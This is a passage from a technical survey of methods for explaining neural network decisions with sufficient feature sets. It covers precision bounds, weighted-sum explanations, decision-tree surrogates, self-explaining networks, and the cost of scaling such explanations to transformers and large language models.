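A set with high average precision can still have low precision at a particular input. The set {3} has an average precision of 13/16 for the neuron, but its precision at the input (0,1,1) is only 1/4. An average of 0.95 allows up to 10% of inputs to have a precision below one half. A bank could use a global set to describe what its network mostly relies on, but not to tell a particular applicant why it refused them a loan.

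As with single decisions, the threshold has to be well above the value for the empty set. For a network that refuses 96% of applications, that value is 0.96² + 0.04², or about 0.92.

A data set may also contain too few matching records, even for a single feature. If every applicant has a different income, income alone has an average precision of 1. Grouping incomes into ranges avoids this, but the result then depends on the ranges.

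Nobody seems to have published experiments on these averages yet. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, calls the earlier work purely theoretical and plans to test it on decision trees and circuits, but gives no results. The plan covers classifiers and data models built as circuits with the same structure, for which the average can be computed efficiently. For other cases, Yang is working on better sampling methods for rare events.

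### A short weighted sum

A feature set shows which features matter but not in which direction or how much. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace it with a weighted sum of at most k features. The sum also works for networks that output a number. In one of their examples, a network sets a loan's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that the applicant's low debt subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

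Each feature is coded as −1 or 1, and the output f(x) lies between −1 and 1. A classifier outputs only −1 or 1. An explanation is a list of weights w, one per feature, that meets two conditions:

- At most k weights are non-zero. A constant term counts as one of them.
- The weighted sum w·x = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n equals f(x). Koriche and colleagues call this *anchoring*.

Two kinds of error measure its quality. Both use the loss (y − y′)²/4, which for a classifier is 0 if two outputs match and 1 if they differ.

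- The *relevance error* R(w) is the average loss between f(z) and f(x) over random inputs z that have the same weighted sum as x.
- The *fidelity error* F(w) is the average loss between w·z and f(z) over all random inputs z.

Relevance error corresponds to one minus precision and is just as hard to minimise. Fidelity error is easier to handle because it involves no condition on z. A program can estimate it by running the network on random inputs and comparing the outputs with the weighted sum.

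The random inputs follow the distribution concentrated around x described earlier, in which each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). Koriche and colleagues prove that

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w).

This is because the two losses are equal at any input z with the same weighted sum as x, since there w·z = w·x = f(x). The fidelity error averages over all inputs, so it includes these losses, multiplied by the probability of drawing such an input. That probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, the probability that all k features keep their values.

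For k = 4, the factor is 2⁴ = 16 under the uniform distribution (σ = 0) and about 1.05⁴, or 1.21, at σ = 3. To guarantee a relevance error of at most 5%, the fidelity error must therefore be below 0.3% at σ = 0 but only below 4.1% at σ = 3. However, the guarantee at σ = 3 is more local. Each feature changes with a probability of just under 5%, so with 40 features a random input differs from x in about two of them.

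The bound can be exact. For the neuron at (1,1,1), consider an explanation that gives feature 3 a weight of 1 and the others 0. Under the uniform distribution, x3 and the output disagree on one of the eight inputs, so the fidelity error is 1/8. The factor is 2, so the bound is 1/4, which equals the relevance error. In other cases the bound is loose, because an explanation can have a low relevance error even though its weighted sum predicts badly elsewhere.

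Inputs with different feature values can have the same weighted sum. For example, if two features each have weight 1, the values 1 and −1 give the same sum as −1 and 1, so the relevance error covers both inputs. The same proof works if z has to agree with x on every feature with a non-zero weight. Those features therefore form a set with a precision of at least 1 − (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w), the same kind of guarantee as in the earlier sections.

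### Finding the weights

Koriche and colleagues fit the weights to a random sample of inputs in two ways. An exact solver searches for the best k features and their weights. A faster method, *iterative hard thresholding*, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then moves them to the nearest values that meet both conditions.

The exact solver guarantees that the error on all inputs is close to the error on the sample, but it needs a large sample, about 2.9 million inputs for 100 features, k = 5, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The fast method has a very weak guarantee. At k = 4 and σ = 0, it allows an error of up to 325 times the best possible fidelity error, before the further factor of 16.

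The experiments used 16 tabular data sets with 12 to 1,652 Boolean features, networks with one or three hidden layers, and ten inputs per data set. The comparison included LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE fits a linear model and uses a random forest to decide which samples count as close to x. The table shows the average fidelity error on six of the data sets, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 sampled inputs.

| Data | Features | Exact solver | Fast method | LIME | MAPLE |
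|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.199 |
| Adult (income) | 42 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
| Nomao (matching places) | 149 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Musk (molecules) | 644 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| California housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Cancer drug response | 1,652 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

The fast method did almost as well as the exact solver, despite its weak guarantee. It took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. The exact solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 features. On the data sets with 149 features or more, it did so within two minutes for only 2 of 60 inputs.

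LIME and MAPLE often have lower fidelity errors because they don't have to meet the same conditions. LIME used five features but never matched the network's output at x exactly. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, its sum was off by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. MAPLE did not match the output in 84% of the tasks, and on one data set it used 598 features on average. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's advantage over the exact solver grew with LIME's error at x. Both of their methods had lower relevance errors than LIME at every setting they tried.

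The proved bound is too loose to guarantee much about these classifications. At k = 5 and σ = 1, the factor is 4.8. Even with the lowest average fidelity error for any of the eight classification data sets, 0.104, the bound guarantees a precision of only about 0.5. The sample of 5,000 inputs is also far too small for the guarantee on sampling error. A user who wants a guarantee for one of these explanations would do better to estimate the precision of its features with fresh samples.

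### Reading explanations from a decision tree

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) imitate the network with a decision tree. A program runs the network on inputs of its choice and builds a tree that gives the same output on nearly all of them. To explain a decision, it follows the input x down the tree and returns the features tested on the way, so a tree of depth k gives an explanation with at most k features.

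The guarantee applies to inputs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of all inputs. This 1% is an average over the leaves, so at most 10% of inputs can end up in leaves where the two disagree more than 10% of the time. The tree and the network disagree on at most another 1% of inputs. For the remaining 89% or more, the features on an input's path through the tree have a precision of at least 0.9.

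The neuron shows how the others can go wrong. A tree that tests only x3 agrees with the neuron on seven of the eight inputs, and the tree's explanation is always {3}. For the neuron, {3} has precision 1 when x3 = 0 and 3/4 at the three inputs where the output is 1. At (0,1,1), where the tree gives the wrong class, the precision is 1/4.

According to Koriche and colleagues, a program can learn a suitable tree in polynomial time if the tree's depth is allowed to grow polynomially with the network's *average certificate complexity*, which is the size of the smallest exact explanation, averaged over all inputs. The method is therefore efficient for networks whose decisions usually have short exact explanations, though the tree's paths may be much longer than those explanations. This is consistent with the hardness results for single decisions, which apply to algorithms that must succeed on every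 input.

Real applicants are not uniformly random, so a bank can't assume that only a few of them will get a bad explanation. But it can estimate each explanation's precision by sampling and discard those that aren't precise enough. The bound by Koriche and colleagues avoids this problem because it holds for each input separately, but it needs a weighted sum that fits the network well near that input.

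### Networks that choose their own feature sets

The last approach changes the network. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks to output an explanation along with each decision, a method they call *sufficient subset training*. The network has a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the explanation S consists of the features whose number reaches a chosen threshold.

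Each training step runs the network twice. The first run produces a class and a set S. For the second run, the program keeps the features in S and replaces the others. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The prediction loss measures errors in the first run. The faithfulness loss is high if the second run doesn't lead to the same class as the first. The size loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output. Without it, the network could select every feature. The weights λ and ξ set the balance between the three losses.

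The replacement values determine what kind of explanation the network learns to give:

- **Baseline.** Every other feature gets a fixed value, such as the mask token that language models see in training.
- **Probabilistic.** The program draws the other features from a distribution, so training aims for high precision.
- **Robust.** The program searches within a small distance of x for values that change the class, so training aims for a distance-restricted exact explanation.

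For an ordinary network, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with baseline values, where one run of the network is enough to check a set. A network trained to produce such a set does so in one run without a search, but nothing guarantees that the set is the smallest or even sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on image and text classification with several network designs. They report that the sets were small and faithful, that they took much less time to produce than with methods that explain a finished network, and that the networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones. In one example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Anchors chose a larger set and SIS chose one that was not sufficient. These results are measurements and don't prove that a set is sufficient, because even robust training only searches for counterexamples and can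 miss them.

The size comparison also involves different classifiers, because the other methods were applied to normally trained networks. Training for short explanations can change which features a network relies on, so a shorter set may come from the change in the network rather than from a better search. This training can also be an advantage, because the network sees partly replaced inputs, which weakens the objection that its outputs on such inputs are meaningless. But the method can't explain a network that is already in use.

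A user can still get a guarantee for an individual decision by testing the proposed set, using a single verifier query for an exact explanation or random samples for a probabilistic one. If the set fails, the user can add features or use one of the slower methods.

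## How the cost grows and which networks are within reach

For each kind of method, the table gives the largest network for which researchers have reported explanations, and roughly how long one explanation took.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest network and input | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, then solver | sufficient for all inputs, subset-minimal | 6 layers of 8 neurons, 784 pixels | 2 min |
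| FAME, then VeriX+ | sufficient within a radius, subset-minimal | convolutional with 20 ReLU neurons, 32 × 32 colour image | 2 min |
| FaVeX | sufficient within a radius | 7 layers, 230,000 ReLU neurons, 32 × 32 colour image | 109 min |
| Sparse additive network | smallest sufficient set within a radius | components with up to two inputs, credit data | 12 min |
| Approximate counting | precision at least T − ε, confidence 1 − δ | binarized, size not reported, 784 pixels | 28 to 345 s |
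| Anchors | precision at least T on its own samples, with a stated confidence | ResNet50, photographs | 119 s |
| Stability certificate | share of blanked features' combinations that keep the class, within ε | Vision Transformer, 196 image patches | 150 runs of the network |
| Sufficient subset training | none, only measured | ResNet50, photographs | under 1 ms |

Bassan, Eliav and Gur measured the times for Anchors and for sufficient subset training. ResNet50 is a standard image classifier with 50 layers.

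### What drives the cost of a proof or a count

A verifier's running time depends mainly on how many ReLU neurons can switch between on and off inside the region, because each one may force another case split. Larger networks and larger radii both increase this number. Running time also rises during a search, because each freed feature enlarges the region.

Subset-minimality is especially expensive, because the verifier has to find a counterexample for every feature that stays in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues put the limit of earlier tools at networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. The much larger networks in their own tests came from research on certified training, which makes it easier for verifiers to prove a network robust. ResNet-2B, the residual network that FAME explained, was also trained against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, the same radius used in its explanations.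 Networks of the same size without such training would probably be harder to explain.

Formula size matters most for a model counter. Yang and colleagues note that a binarized network with a few hundred neurons can already produce millions of variables and clauses. Native neuron rules avoid this growth, but counting solutions remains much harder than determining whether one exists. On their 960 benchmark formulas, the solver with native rules took about one second on average, and at most 75 seconds, to determine whether any permitted input changes the class. The counter built on the same solver left 92 formulas unfinished after 5,000 seconds. Judging from their scores, the counts that finished took about three minutes on average. If the counts in a search for an explanation were equally hard, 30 of them would take about an hour and a half.

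### The price of one deletion pass by sampling

The number of samples depends on the number of features and the tolerance, but not on the size of the network. Running a larger network on each sample does take more computation.

With δ divided equally among the n tests of a deletion pass, Hoeffding's bound gives a total of

n · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²) runs.

The table gives the totals for ε = 0.01 and an overall δ of 0.05. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and can be divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The last column assumes 10,000 runs per second.

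| Features | Runs per test | Runs in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 patches | 44,835 | 8.8 million | 15 min |
| 784 pixels | 51,767 | 41 million | 68 min |
| 150,528 colour values | 78,054 | 12 billion | 14 days |

The number of runs per test grows only with the logarithm of n, so most of the increase comes from the number of tests. Raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 would divide every total by 25.

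The test that allows no failures needs far fewer runs. For the patches, 824 runs per test are enough to guarantee a precision of 0.99, again with δ = 0.05 overall. The whole pass takes at most about 160,000 runs, and fewer in practice because a test can stop at the first failure. But a set with a precision of 0.999 passes only 44% of the time, so the search keeps many patches that it could have freed.

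Jin and colleagues need only 150 runs for an image with 196 patches, about 59,000 times fewer than the 8.8 million. Their tolerance of 0.1 reduces the number of runs by a factor of 100. They also test a single set proposed by a scoring method instead of making 196 tests, which reduces it by a factor of 196, and the lower confidence per test accounts for the remaining factor of 3. Testing one proposed set is therefore practical even for large networks, but it doesn't show whether a smaller set would be enough.

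### Grouping features

Treating each patch as one feature reduces the number of colour-value tests by a factor of 768 without weakening the guarantee. A set of patches is also a set of pixels, and its precision is the same under either description as long as the free values come from the same distribution.

Using whole patches can make an explanation larger than necessary. Suppose five pixels in five different patches determine the class. The shortest explanation in pixels has five, but one made of patches has to include all 1,280 pixels in those patches, and a reader can't tell which of them matter. Patches can also cut across objects, so one patch may show part of an animal and part of the background.

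Grouping also helps verifiers. Boumazouza and colleagues treated the three colour values of each pixel in the ResNet-2B images as one feature, which reduced 3,072 features to 1,024. The last stage of FAME tests the remaining features one at a time and starts again after each success, so in the worst case it computes bounds n(n + 1)/2 times for n features. Grouping lowers that maximum from 4.7 million to about 525,000. Boumazouza and colleagues expect the actual number of computations to grow almost linearly with n. Even with grouping, they ran the search on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

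A user can combine coarse and fine features by first finding a small set of patches and then testing only the pixels inside them. If eight patches remain, the second pass tests 2,048 pixels instead of 50,176. It can find only explanations within those eight patches, so it may miss a shorter one elsewhere.

### The largest transformers with a guarantee

Today's language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token using the other tokens' lists. A Vision Transformer does the same with image patches.

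The largest transformers for which a guarantee was reported in 2025 and 2026 appear to be classifiers from a much older generation. Jin and colleagues' stability certificates cover a Vision Transformer and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model applied to tasks such as recognising emotion, irony and hate speech. These certificates apply only to inputs that have been partly blanked out.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran Anchors on BERT base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. The two tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and, in SNLI, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Anchors' guarantee covers only its own way of replacing words, so the table also shows how often the sets preserved the class when words were replaced with random tokens or with BERT's mask token. SIS, the other method in the table, has no such guarantee.

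| Method | Task | Tokens in the set | Class kept with random tokens | Class kept with mask tokens | Average time | Over 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | reviews | 1.1% | 89% | 40% | 22 s | 20% |
| Anchors, similar words | reviews | 1.2% | 89% | 23% | 20 s | 12% |
| SIS | reviews | 23% | 89% | 98% | 15 s | 0% |
| Anchors | SNLI | 10% | 35% | 40% | 95 s | 4% |
| Anchors, similar words | SNLI | 18% | 29% | 34% | 161 s | 10% |
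| SIS | SNLI | 13% | 45% | 49% | 23 s | 0% |

The 22-second average for Anchors on reviews must exclude runs that hit the time limit, because those alone would bring the average to 120 seconds. Anchors is slow on long texts because every extra word adds candidate rules to sample. *MAnchors* (2025) is designed to reduce this work by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations.

### What it means to free a token

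Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token can only stay the same or be replaced by another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If ten positions are free to vary and each can hold any of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible texts.

Text is awkward for verifiers because it consists of discrete tokens, while verifiers work with continuous regions. A verifier could let the numbers that represent a token vary within a small radius, but the region might contain no other real token, and the guarantee would then cover no other text. A verifier could instead use one yes-or-no input for each of the 30,000 entries in the vocabulary. Boumazouza and colleagues say their bounds support such inputs. However, plain intervals would also allow all 30,000 inputs to be "yes" at once, which corresponds to no text and makes the bounds very loose.

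Transformers are also harder to analyse because they multiply neuron outputs together and use smooth functions, so splitting ReLU neurons into on and off cases is not enough to answer every query. FaVeX was developed for ReLU networks and would need different bounds and case splits to handle transformers.

Sampling avoids both problems but needs a distribution for the replacement tokens, and the choice of distribution affects the result far more than sampling error does. With the same anchors, the predicted class stayed the same for 89% of the film reviews when the replacements were random tokens, but for only 40% when they were mask tokens. On SNLI, the figure with random tokens was 35%, which is hardly better than chance for three classes.

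Each common replacement has a weakness:

- **Random tokens** produce nonsense that the model never met in training.
- **Mask tokens** suit BERT, which saw them in training, but most current language models learn to predict the next token and have no mask token.
- **Similar words** keep the text readable but test only small changes in meaning.
- **Text from another language model** can be realistic, but a model that writes from left to right cannot easily take account of fixed words that come later. Realistic text can also restore the information that was removed, as in the earlier example of the boat and the water.

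The choice of replacement tokens also affects how long an explanation needs to be. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained versions of BERT to select their own explanations. On film reviews, the explanations contained 29% of the tokens when the rest were replaced with mask tokens, and 50% when the rest were replaced with random ones. For one negative review, words such as "don't" and "off" were enough with mask tokens, while the explanation for random tokens included longer phrases such as "really hard". Random words can sound positive, so the explanation needs more evidence to outweigh them.

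### When the output is a long text

Precision is of little use for long answers, because a model rarely gives the same one twice. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and repeats each one with probability 0.99, given that it has repeated all the earlier ones. Even with the entire prompt fixed, it reproduces the whole answer about 37% of the time. With a threshold of T = 0.95, even the full set of prompt tokens would not qualify as an explanation.

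An explanation therefore needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. *TokenShapley* (2025), which scores the tokens of a source text by their contribution to an answer, describes the vague notion of a "label" for tokens as an obstacle. The simplest solution is to ask for a one-word answer, such as "approve" or "refuse", and treat it as the class. Another is to explain each token of the answer separately, with the earlier tokens fixed, but a long answer then needs hundreds of explanations.

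A second model could also judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the guarantee would then cover the judge's verdicts, not whether the meanings actually match. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the sampled answers, a measured precision of 0.95 might correspond to a true precision of 0.93.

Recent methods for long answers calculate scores instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much each prompt token contributes to the probability of the whole response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) ranks the prompt's sentences by their influence on the answer sentences the user picks. It uses a separate surrogate model, so producing an explanation takes no further calls to the language model. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that even a formal explanation of a surrogate may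 not hold for the original model.

### Models of current commercial size

A search of preprints on 6 December 2026 found no formal explanation for a language model of current commercial size, and no feature set whose precision for such a model was guaranteed by sampling. Companies usually give outsiders access only to these models' outputs, which rules out using verifiers and model counters. Prompts can also be very long, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens for leading models according to *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026). The attribution methods that paper lists for these models produce relevance scores.

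Sampling needs only outputs, so the main obstacle for short answers is cost. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences that asks for a decision to approve or refuse a loan. With an overall δ of 0.05, one deletion pass takes the following number of runs:

| Features | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 53 million | 2.1 million |
| 40 sentences | 1.5 million | 59,000 |

Assuming each run costs one cent, an explanation in single tokens at the smaller tolerance costs about $530,000, while one in whole sentences at the larger tolerance costs about $590. The sentence-level explanation could show that three sentences of the application preserve the decision with a stated probability, but not which words in them matter.
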